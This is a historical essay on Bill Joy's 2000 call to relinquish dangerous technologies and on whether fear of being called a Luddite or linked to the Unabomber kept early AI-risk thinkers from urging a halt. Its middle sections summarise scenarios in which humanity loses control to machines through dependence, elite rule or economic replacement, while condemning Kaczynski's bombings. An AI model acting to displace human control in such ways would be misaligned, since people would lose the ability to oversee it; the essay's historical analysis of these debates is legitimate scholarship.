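# Bill Joy's call to relinquish dangerous technologies, and the fear of being taken for a Luddite

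## Luddites, the Unabomber and the transhumanists before 2000

In April 2000 Wired magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could endanger the survival of humanity, and that people should give up some research in these fields. He called this relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge in order to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous. He also quoted, and partly agreed with, a passage from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people with home-made bombs in the name of a revolution against industrial society.

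Around the same time, a small number of people, most of them enthusiasts for advanced technology, had begun to argue that artificial intelligence might destroy humanity. Few of them called for relinquishment, as Joy did. They mostly proposed to build AI safely, and prominent calls to halt it came only in the 2020s. One possible reason is that they feared a call for a halt would make them sound like Luddites or like Kaczynski. But this "fear of association" is a guess about motives, and several other explanations don't depend on it.

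### The Luddites and their name

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817. On 11 March 1811, troops in Nottingham broke up a crowd demanding more work and better wages. That night, workers smashed textile machinery in a nearby village, according to Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against*. The movement took its name from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who had supposedly taken a hammer to his knitting frame decades earlier. He almost certainly never existed. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* reproduces a December 1811 notice, issued "by order of King Lud", that threatens death to anyone who informs on the frame-breakers.

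The Luddites' aims were narrower than their reputation suggests. Many were skilled machine operators, and the stocking frame, a common target, was a design more than two hundred years old. Kevin Binfield, who edited a collection of their writings, told Smithsonian magazine that they "were totally fine with machines". They targeted manufacturers who used machines to get around standard labour practices, and they wanted trained workers to run the machines for decent pay. They also petitioned and wrote to officials. Parliament responded by making machine-breaking a capital crime, and the government sent 12,000 troops, which Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* describes as more than Britain was then using against Napoleon on the continent. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Macmillan puts the total hanged at sixty to seventy.

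"Luddite" began as the name of a labour movement and became an insult. Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a history of the rebellion, told NPR's *Get with the times* (2026) that prosecutors painted the Luddites as misguided vandals from the start and that business interests soon found the word useful. "Nobody wants to be associated with a loser," he said. The word's general sense came later, though. The Wordorigins entry *Luddite* (2025) finds that for over a century writers used the word rarely, and only for the historical machine-breakers. In the late 1940s it widened to cover anyone who objected to new technology. It was already appearing in disclaimers by February 1947, when a Houston Chronicle columnist assured readers that he was not suggesting "a Luddite attitude toward atomic energy" before he asked for more regard for social consequences. Google's word counts show a 300-fold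 rise in its use between 1960 and 2000, though the entry advises treating that figure with caution.

MIT Technology Review's *Look Out for the Luddite Label* (1997) opens with "I'm no Luddite, but…", a phrase that by the 1990s people habitually used before even the mildest criticism of a technology. The column argued that the label keeps critics out of policy debates. As an example, it cited an advisory council of President Clinton's that filled a panel on computers in schools almost entirely with known supporters and did not invite prominent sceptics such as Neil Postman and Larry Cuban. This is a columnist's reading, and the council may have had other reasons for its choices. Still, the column is evidence that critics of technology at the time thought the label could keep them from being heard.

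A few people took the name for themselves. The psychologist Chellis Glendinning published "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto" in 1990, according to The Conversation's *What's a Luddite*. She proposed dismantling nuclear, chemical and electromagnetic technologies and genetic engineering. The "neo-Luddites" of the 1990s were a loose collection of writers and activists, including Wendell Berry and Kirkpatrick Sale, who favoured organic farming, local economies and a slower pace of life. MIT Technology Review insisted that they did not oppose technology as such. That description fits Berry, who wrote lovingly about farm implements, better than it fits Glendinning.

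Most neo-Luddites were peaceful. Sale had a large part in writing the manifesto of the Second Luddite Congress, which tried to define neo-Luddites as people who reject violence. The congress opened in a Quaker meeting hall in Barnesville, Ohio, on 13 April 1996, ten days after the FBI arrested Kaczynski.

### The Unabomber

Kaczynski was a former mathematics professor who lived in a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted 16 bombs. His early targets were universities and airlines, so the FBI code-named the case UNABOM. The FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008) counts three dead and 24 injured. *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (Fleming 2024) and newspaper reports of the time give 23 injured.

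One of the injured was David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. On 24 June 1993 he opened a parcel that exploded, nearly killing him and leaving him with a maimed right hand and lasting damage to his right eye. Gelernter worked in the same field as Joy and his colleagues. He had helped design Linda, a system that lets programs running in parallel share their work, and Joy credited it as the inspiration for parts of Sun's software.

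In June 1995 Kaczynski sent a 35,000-word essay to the New York Times and the Washington Post. He signed it "FC", for Freedom Club, and threatened to kill again unless a newspaper printed it. That August, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported, FBI agents hand-delivered copies to more than 50 professors, hoping that one would recognise the author. The two newspapers debated for nearly three months. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh then asked them to publish, and on 19 September the Post carried the text as an eight-page section. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Praises Newspapers for Printing Unabomber's Tract* (1995) reported that President Clinton applauded the papers, while a journalism professor at Columbia said they had "clearly made the wrong call". The text also went online. One reason, according to an announcement quoted in Crime Library's *Ted Kaczynski*, was that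 internet users were exactly the type of people who had been receiving the bombs.

Kaczynski's brother David recognised the ideas in the manifesto and gave the FBI old letters to compare with it. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in January 1998 and went to prison for life.

*Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995) claimed that the Industrial Revolution had been a disaster for humanity, because the system it created deprives people of dignity and autonomy and no reform can prevent this. The manifesto argued that the system had better collapse soon, because the bigger it grows, the worse its collapse will be. It therefore called for a revolution, with or without violence, against "the economic and technological basis of the present society".

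This goes much further than asking scientists to give up a few lines of research, but the diagnoses overlap. Smithsonian magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested* quotes the manifesto's charge that "technophiles" are "taking us all on an utterly reckless ride into the unknown", and a person could agree with that sentence while finding everything Kaczynski did abhorrent. The manifesto was also hard to dismiss as raving. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, whom Fleming quotes, called its language "clear, precise and calm". Fleming, who worked from the papers that the FBI took from the cabin, also concludes that Kaczynski's motives were anti-technological and that he drew almost none of his ideas from environmentalist sources. Environmentalists could therefore fairly say that he had little to do with them, which was harder for critics of technology to say.

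### The circle that discussed AI risk

The people who first worried seriously about superhuman AI were transhumanists, the opposite of Luddites. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. In the 1990s, their libertarian-leaning branch called itself extropian. Max More and Tom Bell had started the magazine Extropy in 1988. The Extropians mailing list followed a few years later, and its subscribers argued about life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), copying minds into computers, and machines cleverer than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught young writer on AI, all posted there.

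The Foresight Institute was older and somewhat more respectable. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded it in California in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology, which Drexler pictured as tiny machines that build things atom by atom. In *Engines of Creation*, published the same year, he wrote that such machines could repair an ageing body, but could also consume the living world if they copied themselves without limit.

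Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, set up the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000, a few months after Joy's essay. The "singularity" is the point at which intelligence greater than human takes over the progress of technology. The institute first meant to hasten that point by building such an intelligence. Over the next few years, the danger of such an intelligence became its main concern, under Yudkowsky's heading of "Friendly AI", meaning advanced AI whose goals stay good for humanity.

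Most members of this circle wanted the very technologies they thought dangerous. Anyone who believed that superintelligence would cure ageing would also have believed that each year of delay meant tens of millions of deaths, and would have resisted a halt even without fearing the Luddite label. The idea that they feared the label is also odd, because strangers were unlikely to mistake a man who had arranged to have his head frozen for a Luddite. They were more likely to think him a crank who expected too much of technology. If the label did threaten him, it was among his friends, or later, when he wanted scientists and donors to listen to him.

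### Four explanations for rejecting a halt

The first transhumanists to worry about AI may have thought a halt was impossible. According to the infeasibility argument, careful researchers would obey a ban while careless ones kept working, so the technology would still be developed, but by worse people. Anyone who believes this has reason to oppose a halt, however frightening the technology is.

Or they thought the technology's benefits were worth the risk, an argument that More and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both made against Joy.

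Fear of association is a different sort of reason because it concerns how a proposal looks, not whether it is right. The fear can be personal, as when a researcher expects to lose standing or funding, or tactical, as when a small movement decides that one comparison with Kaczynski would drive away all its listeners.

Finally, they may have feared what an alarmed public would do. Frightened legislators might pass clumsy laws that stop safety research along with everything else. Governments that hear of a decisive technology might also race each other to build it in secret. This fear is easy to confuse with fear of association, because both lead people to keep quiet.

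Two thought experiments help to separate these motives. In the first, pressing a button would end the dangerous research everywhere, and nobody would ever learn who pressed it. People who reject a halt only because they think it impossible would press the button. So would people who fear being seen in bad company, because the act is secret, and people who fear public alarm, because there would be none. People who want the technology would not. In the second, Nobel laureates lead a large public campaign for a halt. People who fear bad company would gladly join, those who fear public alarm would worry more, and those who think a halt impossible would ask how the campaigners would enforce one.

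Nobody had such a button, so the evidence must come from what people wrote and did. Their public reasons are the easiest evidence to find, but also the weakest. A writer who feared being called a Luddite would be unlikely to say so in print. He would give a more respectable reason, and the infeasibility argument was always available. The label and the argument also overlap. An essay on the Rochester Institute of Technology's website lists the "basic truths" that a Luddite supposedly fails to grasp, including that innovation can't be stopped and that stifling it helps countries such as China and Russia. By that standard, anyone who questions the infeasibility argument is a Luddite.

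People's letters and mailing-list posts are better evidence than their papers. Fear of association is a more likely explanation if they agreed with Joy in private but disowned him in public, and a less likely one if they gave the same reasons in both settings. However, mailing lists that anyone could join were only partly private, and their members knew that.

Wording that changes with the audience is also informative, but a disclaimer alone is weak evidence. The RIT essayist says that telling audiences he is not a Luddite puts them at ease, and he then makes his criticisms anyway. The columnist of 1947 did much the same. The hypothesis holds only if someone softened a proposal or held back from a campaign because of the label.

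People sometimes explain later why they kept silent, which can settle questions that documents leave open. But this testimony has a bias, because once calls for a halt have become respectable, it is more comfortable to remember being afraid to speak than being wrong. Such an account deserves more weight when something written at the time supports it.

Silence is the hardest evidence to interpret, because all four explanations predict it. Timing can help a little. Fear of association should grow after an act of violence and fade as respected people endorse a halt, whereas belief in the infeasibility argument should depend more on how many firms and countries can build the technology. It is also possible that people who would have favoured a halt in the 1990s seldom joined the Extropians list. In that case, the circle's near-unanimity reflects who joined it, and fear isn't needed to explain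 it.

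## Joy's essay and its use of the Unabomber manifesto

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. He was at Telecosm, George Gilder's technology conference, sitting with the philosopher John Searle, when Ray Kurzweil came over and he and Searle resumed a debate from a panel that had just ended, which Joy had missed. Kurzweil said that technology would advance faster and faster and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle said this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. The moderator of a discussion of Kurzweil's book at the conference confirms the season and gives the place as Lake Tahoe (Mind Matters, 2021).

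Joy had heard such talk before and thought of it as science fiction, but he took it seriously this time because he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Searle's objection is little comfort, since a machine doesn't have to be conscious to displace people. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described a future of near immortality through robotics. After reading it, Joy was sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

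In a panel discussion published as *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil recalled that critics had faulted his first book for neglecting the dangers of technology. He therefore gave the dangers more attention in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where he included a long extract from the Unabomber manifesto.

### "The New Luddite Challenge"

The extract appeared under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge". Its author supposes that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people, then considers two cases.

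In the first scenario, the machines make all the decisions. People leave more and more decisions to them because the results are better, though nobody deliberately hands over power and the machines don't seize it. In time, the decisions needed to keep society running become too complex for any human to make, and people depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide".

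In the second case, a tiny elite keeps control of the machines. Everyone else controls a car or a personal computer at most, and nobody needs their labour any more. A ruthless elite may exterminate them, while a humane one may use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they die out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" may instead take care of them, with hobbies to keep them busy and "treatment" for anyone who is dissatisfied. Kaczynski thinks people in such a world might be happy but would have no more freedom than domestic animals.

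Readers of Kurzweil's book had to turn the page to learn that Theodore Kaczynski had written the extract. Joy would hand friends the book, let them read the extract, and watch their reaction when they found out who wrote it. He later did the same to the readers of Wired, printing the whole extract, more than 400 words, before naming Kaczynski. Readers who had found the reasoning plausible then had to consider whether knowing who wrote it made it less so.

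Joy called Kaczynski's actions "murderous and, in my view, criminally insane". One of the bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, and Joy had felt that he could easily be the next target. Kaczynski was "clearly a Luddite", he wrote, but saying so didn't dismiss the argument, and he admitted to seeing "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He conceded nothing to the revolution that the rest of the manifesto called for. His essay brought the manifesto new readers, though he half thought the newspapers should have refused to publish it. In a footnote he agreed with Gelernter, who had written that he would have told them not to publish it and then added a doubtful "I guess".

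After several paragraphs about his career, including his work on the Unix operating system and on microprocessors, Joy wrote, "I trust it is clear that I am not a Luddite." He added that the Industrial Revolution had immeasurably improved everyone's life, the opposite of the manifesto's opening claim. Later he defended two friends, the environmental writers Amory and Hunter Lovins. They had criticised genetically engineered crops, and a New York Times headline had warned that "the Luddites" might keep a vitamin-enriched rice from the world. Joy asked whether the Lovinses were Luddites and answered, "Certainly not." He even explained that his grandmother, a nurse who distrusted the overuse of antibiotics, was not an enemy of progress.

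Joy accepted "Luddite" as an insult and disputed only who deserved it, rejecting the label for himself. He evidently expected readers to call him a Luddite, but he didn't soften his proposal to avoid it. The proposal was more drastic than what most self-described critics of technology had asked for.

### The argument for relinquishment

Other people's forecasts pushed Joy in the same direction. The roboticist Hans Moravec had written that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. His example was the marsupials of South America, which northern mammals nearly eliminated within a few thousand years after the Isthmus of Panama rose. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robotic industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans couldn't afford to live. Joy found this "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". He then flew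 to Los Angeles to consult the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis, who told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This was meant to be reassuring, but people lose control in much the same way in Kaczynski's first case.

Joy's own argument begins with self-replication. He thought robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnological machines were all dangerous because they could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, "one bot can become many". Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years. Uncontrolled copying there can at worst bring down a network, but he thought it could do far more damage in the physical world. He took his most extreme example from Eric Drexler, who had imagined artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. Nanotechnologists called this the "gray goo" problem,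 and Joy noted that a simple laboratory accident could cause it.

The nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century mostly required large facilities, and nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require neither large facilities nor rare materials, so individuals and small groups with the knowledge could cause a catastrophe, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies rather than governments were developing these technologies, for profit, and Joy wrote that there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers".

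Joy wrote about "extreme individuals", but he told Walker later in 2000, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that a megalomaniac out of a James Bond film worried him less than a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw. The distinction matters because police can look for bad intentions, which a company making an honest mistake doesn't have.

Joy's claim that knowledge alone is enough for mass destruction is easiest to believe about an engineered virus and fits robots less well. When he turned to intelligent machines, he relied mainly on Moravec, in whose scenario ordinary firms, not rogue individuals, build robots for ordinary reasons and humans lose the competition with them. The essay therefore describes two dangers, one from misuse or accident and one from replacement, and a measure that prevents the first wouldn't necessarily prevent the second.

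Joy thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. Until 1999 he had expected Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, to reach physical limits around 2010. Then a physicist friend, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy now expected another thirty years of progress to produce computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000, which is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months. He judged that such machines would be "sufficient to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec".

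That last inference is the weak one because it assumes that fast enough hardware will produce intelligence. Yet Joy wrote a few lines later that in all his years of designing software and processors, he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. He also became less sure of the hardware, and told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that Moore's law might stop holding around 2014.

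Joy cited two estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and remarked that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Joy gave no time span for either estimate and didn't explain how either man had reached it, so the estimates show only that two people who had thought about the question were worried. Kurzweil's is still striking, because he was the most optimistic person in the essay and was prepared to accept a risk of almost one in two.

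Joy then considered two ways to escape these dangers. The first was to leave Earth and colonise the galaxy using self-copying probes. He asked who would take responsibility for most of humanity, who would be left behind, and he suspected that the dangers would follow the colonists anyway. The second was to build shields. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological immune system for the whole biosphere, but Joy feared that it could attack the biosphere, as a malfunctioning human immune system attacks the body. He wrote that shields against engineered germs or robots would face similar difficulties, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. He concluded that relinquishment was "the only realistic alternative".

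Joy argued for relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives, but he considered only a few. He hardly considered whether people could build safe intelligent machines. He mentioned in passing Moravec's suggestion of laws requiring robots to be "nice", with a footnote on Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The people who soon took up Friendly AI were working on an option that he had not ruled out.

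Joy's objection to shields also applies to relinquishment. He told Walker that defence loses to offence because it "has to be perfect", since a defender must stop every virus and an attacker needs only one. But if knowledge alone is enough to cause a catastrophe, a ban also has to be close to perfect, because one group that ignores it can do the damage. Joy wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, can be freely copied, and that "once they are out, they are out". He could have replied that an imperfect ban still leaves fewer people with the dangerous knowledge, and that holding back from research, unlike building a shield, creates no new hazard. That reply is reasonable, but it makes relinquishment a way to reduce the risk, which is less than Joy claimed for it.

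### The bomb and the weapons conventions

Joy's main historical example was the atomic bomb, which he used chiefly to warn that such work is hard to stop once it is under way. J. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues at Los Alamos set out to build the bomb because Hitler might get one. Germany surrendered before they had finished, and some of the physicists felt that the work should perhaps stop. Oppenheimer argued for continuing because the United Nations, which was about to be founded, ought to know about such weapons in advance. Joy found this reason strange and thought it more likely that the first test was too close to give up. The physicists went ahead with the test even though an early calculation had suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A later calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. On the bombing of Hiroshima, Joy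 quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said that "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no".

After the war, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which Oppenheimer helped to write, proposed that nations hand their nuclear weapons work over to an international agency. Joy called this a form of relinquishment. The report led to the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in June 1946 and which was never adopted. Joy cited the historian Richard Rhodes, who blamed the sanctions that Bernard Baruch had insisted on adding, but also thought Stalin would almost certainly have refused anyway. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

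Joy concluded that the opportunity to avoid a nuclear arms race had passed quickly and that people should act sooner this time. But a defender of the infeasibility argument could cite the same history as evidence. The 1946 plan to control the bomb failed even though only one country had the bomb, some of its inventors had helped design the plan, and everybody had seen what the bomb did to two cities. Joy thought the new technologies would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because governments could detect atomic tests by their radioactivity and could keep weapons research inside national laboratories.

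Joy cited biological weapons as a case in which relinquishment had worked. The United States had stopped developing them unilaterally and without preconditions. Joy said it did so because it realised that such weapons were hard to create but easy to copy, so rogue nations or terrorists could acquire whatever America invented. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 turned this restraint into international law. Joy hoped that humanity could go on to abolish nuclear weapons and get into "a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies".

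This is a better precedent than the Baruch Plan because the reasoning is so close to Joy's own. A country gave up a powerful technology out of self-interest, having seen that its own research would arm its enemies. But the treaties ban only weapons and leave biologists and chemists free to study the same organisms and compounds for peaceful purposes, whereas Joy proposed to limit the pursuit of knowledge itself. The Soviet Union also violated the 1972 convention by running a large secret biological weapons programme for years after signing it, which Joy did not mention.

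### What Joy wanted people to stop

To enforce a ban, Joy called for a verification regime "similar to that for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale". Inspectors would have to work in cyberspace as well as in physical facilities. Companies would have to open up their research, and would presumably get new kinds of protection for their intellectual property in return. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom. The biological convention was an odd model because, unlike the chemical convention, it has never had an inspectorate.

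Joy also saw that relinquishing these technologies would be harder to verify than relinquishing weapons. Verification, he wrote, is harder when forbidden activities are difficult to tell from legitimate ones, and genetics, nanotechnology and robotics "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses". An inspector would learn very little from finding a laboratory full of gene-sequencing machines or a building full of programmers, whereas a nerve agent in a warehouse is a violation in itself.

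Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to have the courage to expose violations, even at great personal sacrifice. He cited Hans Bethe, a senior veteran of the Manhattan Project, who had called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. Later in 2000, Joy repeated the proposal at a conference in Camden, Maine. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* pointed out that a London group called the Institute for Social Invention had already written such an oath, in which scientists vow to practise their profession "with conscience and dignity". It's hard to see which experiment those words would rule out. An oath can help people refuse work they already believe is wrong, but somebody first has to say which work is wrong.

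Joy named robotics as one of the three dangerous fields, but he never identified a line of AI research, a type of program or a level of ability at which researchers should stop. His own reasoning implies that people should give up faster computers, since he expected these to make intelligent robots possible by 2030. He may not have liked that conclusion, having helped to design three microprocessor architectures. He came close to it when he wrote that he might be building tools for "the technology that may replace our species", and that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe that his work made the world more dangerous. He could "imagine such a day may come". He had apparently not reached that point by 2003, when he told Reiss that if someone gave him machines a thousand times as powerful, he ought to be able to do "something radically better" with them.

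Reiss also asked Joy about the essay's lack of solutions. Joy answered that the essay wouldn't have been as striking with them, and that he had published a short list of suggestions in the Washington Post soon afterwards. He had since written two book manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought was no longer necessary after the attacks of September 2001. The second proposed solutions, but he was holding it back because he wasn't satisfied with them. He also no longer seemed to want an inspection regime, at least not one run by governments. "People in the various scientific communities have to police themselves," he said, and he thought only a catastrophe would make them accept it.

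Some years later, when Huang interviewed him for *How much do we need to know?*, Joy was arguing more narrowly for limiting access to information and technologies that could give malign individuals unprecedented power. His venture capital firm had also announced $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparation. That spending is sensible, but it pays for a shield, and in 2000 he had argued that shields against genetic engineering couldn't be ready in time and would be as dangerous as the threat. By the time of the interview, he had moved some way towards his critics' position.

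### Whether the argument needed Kaczynski

None of the steps in Joy's argument from self-replication to relinquishment depends on the extract. Kaczynski wrote in it about dependence on machines and about a ruling elite, but not about self-copying germs, small groups with dangerous knowledge or shields that fail. Joy barely returned to the elite after quoting the passage. The part about dependence does add something, because it describes how people could lose control of machines without anyone making an obvious mistake. But Moravec had supplied a similar story, which Joy could have used without quoting a bomber.

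Joy also made the case without Kaczynski, both before and after the essay. On 2 October 1999 he spoke to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences at the ceremony for its new members. The Academy later printed the speech as *Technology and humanity reach crossroads*, with a note calling the Wired essay an expanded version. The speech already contains much of the essay's worry, including machines a million times more powerful by 2029 and technologies that small groups could misuse. Joy referred his audience to Drexler, Kurzweil, Moravec and Jeremy Rifkin for descriptions of the dangers. He didn't mention Kaczynski there, or when he explained self-replication and the weakness of defence in the interview with Walker the next year.

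The Academy talk also lacks any call for relinquishment. Joy asked only for a discussion about "what we want to become". His request to a room of eminent scholars was milder than his later proposal, but the difference is only weak evidence that he feared being associated with Kaczynski. The talk was brief and ceremonial, and Joy may not yet have settled on relinquishment. If he had feared the association, he would hardly have put Kaczynski near the top of a magazine cover story later.

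The essay also uses Kaczynski as an example of the danger, and he is harder to replace in this role than as the author of an argument. Joy remembered Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist releases a plague in revenge for the murder of his family. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," he wrote. In that sentence, Kaczynski is a gifted and isolated man who wants to do as much harm as he can but has only home-made bombs. The example supports Joy's case about small groups, but it relies on Kaczynski's crimes, and Joy could have used it without quoting the manifesto.

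Quoting Kaczynski had advantages. Joy was explaining how he came to be worried, and leaving out the passage that had troubled him most would have been less than honest. A hostile reader could then have pointed out the resemblance between their arguments and made Joy look evasive. Joy also names Kaczynski only after quoting him, which shows better than an explicit argument would have that a claim doesn't become false because a murderer holds it.

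Joy's way of presenting the quotation had worked well when he handed friends a book, but readers who skimmed the essay on the web lost track of who was saying what. Kevin Kilty's critique *Bill Joy's Fears* (2000), published on his own website, says that Joy "refers to his concerns as 'New Luddite' thinking", but the phrase came from the heading on the extract. The introduction to a hostile article, *Tidings of Joy (NOT)*, describes the essay as "complete with a friendly reference to the Unabomber". Joy told Reiss that he stood by everything he had written, but wished that people reading it on the web could tell more easily when he was quoting someone else, "the Unabomber, for instance".

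Kaczynski also gained from Joy's essay. In the summer of 2001, Slashdot's *A.I. and the Future* opened with his prediction that people would drift into dependence on intelligent machines, and set it beside the visions of Steven Spielberg and Kurzweil, as if he were another forecaster. Later, the publisher of Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery* used Joy's concession that there was merit in "this single passage" as an endorsement in the opening pages. The publisher cut Joy's statement that Kaczynski's actions were murderous and replaced "this single passage" with "[Kaczynski's writing]", which turned a remark about one extract into praise for all his work.

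Quoting the Unabomber was less risky for Joy than for most people. In a mailing-list post of 15 March 2000, *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, Trei urged readers to take the essay seriously, arguing that Joy was not a nut and had "reputation capital to burn". A graduate student who quoted the Unabomber with partial approval would have had no such capital. If fear of association did keep people from calling for a halt, it would probably have affected researchers with less secure reputations, and Joy's boldness is weak evidence about them.

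Joy wrote that others who knew about the dangers were "strangely silent". When he pressed them, they told him that the dangers were nothing new, that experts had already written about them, and that universities were full of bioethicists who studied them. In his account, nobody mentioned a fear of being taken for a Luddite or associated with people like the Unabomber. That omission proves little, but boredom and the belief that someone else is handling the problem are also plausible explanations for the silence.

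The closest comparison is Kurzweil, who had published the same extract a year before Joy did. In his book, an invented reader named Molly objects to having a confessed murderer as a spokesman and says that terrorism makes the terrorist's ideas look crazy. Kurzweil replies that part of the mind concludes that the thesis must be as evil as the act, while another part wonders whether a more moderate version of it might be legitimate. Kurzweil concedes about as much here as Joy does with "some merit".

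There is little sign that it hurt Kurzweil's reputation. Years later he said in the American Foundation for the Blind's *An Oral History Interview with Ray Kurzweil, Part 3 of 4* that people considered his book optimistic, even though he had discussed the dangers in it. The publisher of *Technological Slavery* did embarrass him by claiming him as an admirer alongside Joy, but that was much later. Kurzweil drew a different conclusion from Joy's. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mapping the pace of artificial intelligence* quoted him in 1999 as saying that stopping computer technology would mean repealing economic competition, and "It's not going to happen."

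This suggests that quoting Kaczynski was risky only for someone who also wanted to stop some technologies from being developed. Kurzweil and Joy aren't perfectly comparable, because Kurzweil's extract took up a few pages of a 400-page book, while Joy's came near the start of a cover story that anyone could read online. Still, if Joy's conclusion prompted the comparison with Kaczynski, omitting the quotation would not have prevented it, and anyone else who proposed a halt could expect the same treatment without quoting the manifesto.

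## How the press, technologists and nanotechnology researchers received the essay

On Sunday 12 March 2000, the day before Joy's essay went on sale in Wired, Garreau (2000) wrote in the Washington Post article *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* that Joy was "essentially agreeing, to his horror, with a core argument of the Unabomber". Garreau described that argument as the claim that advanced technology threatens the human species. This was a loose summary. Kaczynski's main complaint was that industrial society takes away people's dignity and autonomy, and Joy got most of his worry about extinction from Moravec and Drexler.

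The New York Times followed on Monday. Markoff (2000) wrote that Joy "insists he is not a Luddite, and yet" thought the nation's technologists hadn't adequately addressed the issues Kaczynski raised. Joy had seen some merit in the reasoning "in this single passage", but Markoff ended the quotation at "reasoning". Omitting the last four words makes Joy seem to concede something to Kaczynski's argument as a whole.

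Neither reporter used Kaczynski to dismiss Joy, however. Both treated Joy's standing as the news. A co-founder of Sun who half agreed with the Unabomber was more newsworthy than a contented executive or an unknown pessimist. Garreau quoted the internet pioneer Stewart Brand, who called Joy "the adult in the room", and Markoff noted that such warnings had usually come from social critics or scientists outside the mainstream. On Tuesday, The Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) put his reputation in the headline.

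Joy's answers were weaker when the reporters asked him what to do. When Garreau asked how he personally would stop the progression he feared, Joy talked about Sun's struggle to be an ethical innovator, then gave up: "We are tool builders. I'm trailing off here." The same week he proposed relinquishment, he told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world, which is most of the argument that relinquishment is infeasible.

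### Silicon Valley and the Stanford panel

Markoff also asked other technologists for their views, including Nathan Myhrvold, who was on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer. Myhrvold replied that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, he thought because change frightened them. He didn't use the word "Luddite", but he made much the same charge by attributing the warning to the fears of the people who give it. He added that such predictions usually claim that the next generation of technology is the one that is really different. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but Joy had identified the difference as self-replication, which Myhrvold's quoted answer doesn't address.

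Three weeks later, most of the industry had lost interest. Chaudhry (2000) reported this in *Valley to Bill Joy*, a Wired News story whose headline ended with the sound of snoring. She quoted Joy as saying that there had been no "broad outpouring of concern within the industry" and that ordinary people seemed quicker to understand the point. She also reported reasons for the indifference. The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle called relinquishment impossible and foolish, because other countries might develop the technology. Moravec said that people would turn into robots and that this was "both inevitable and desirable". John Koza, who worked on genetic programming (a way of evolving computer programs), said that scientists had discussed all these issues in the early 1990s.

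Merkle was making the infeasibility argument, Moravec wanted the outcome that Joy feared, and Koza had heard Joy's arguments before. Chaudhry's article also contains a more mundane explanation. The theologian Jennifer Cobb told her that Silicon Valley cared mainly about building companies that could go public as fast as possible. The dot-com boom peaked in March 2000, and people who are about to get rich from a technology have a reason to ignore an essay against it even if they don't fear being called Luddites.

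Nobody in the article said that agreeing with Joy would be embarrassing, but anyone who felt that way would have been unlikely to tell a reporter.

Joy met several of his critics on 1 April, when Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, held a symposium at Stanford called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* lists the other speakers as Kurzweil, Moravec, Merkle, Koza, John Holland, Kevin Kelly and Frank Drake. The lecture hall and an overflow room with a video link both filled up. Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, an eyewitness account, reports that Hofstadter admitted he had invited no serious sceptics about intelligent machines.

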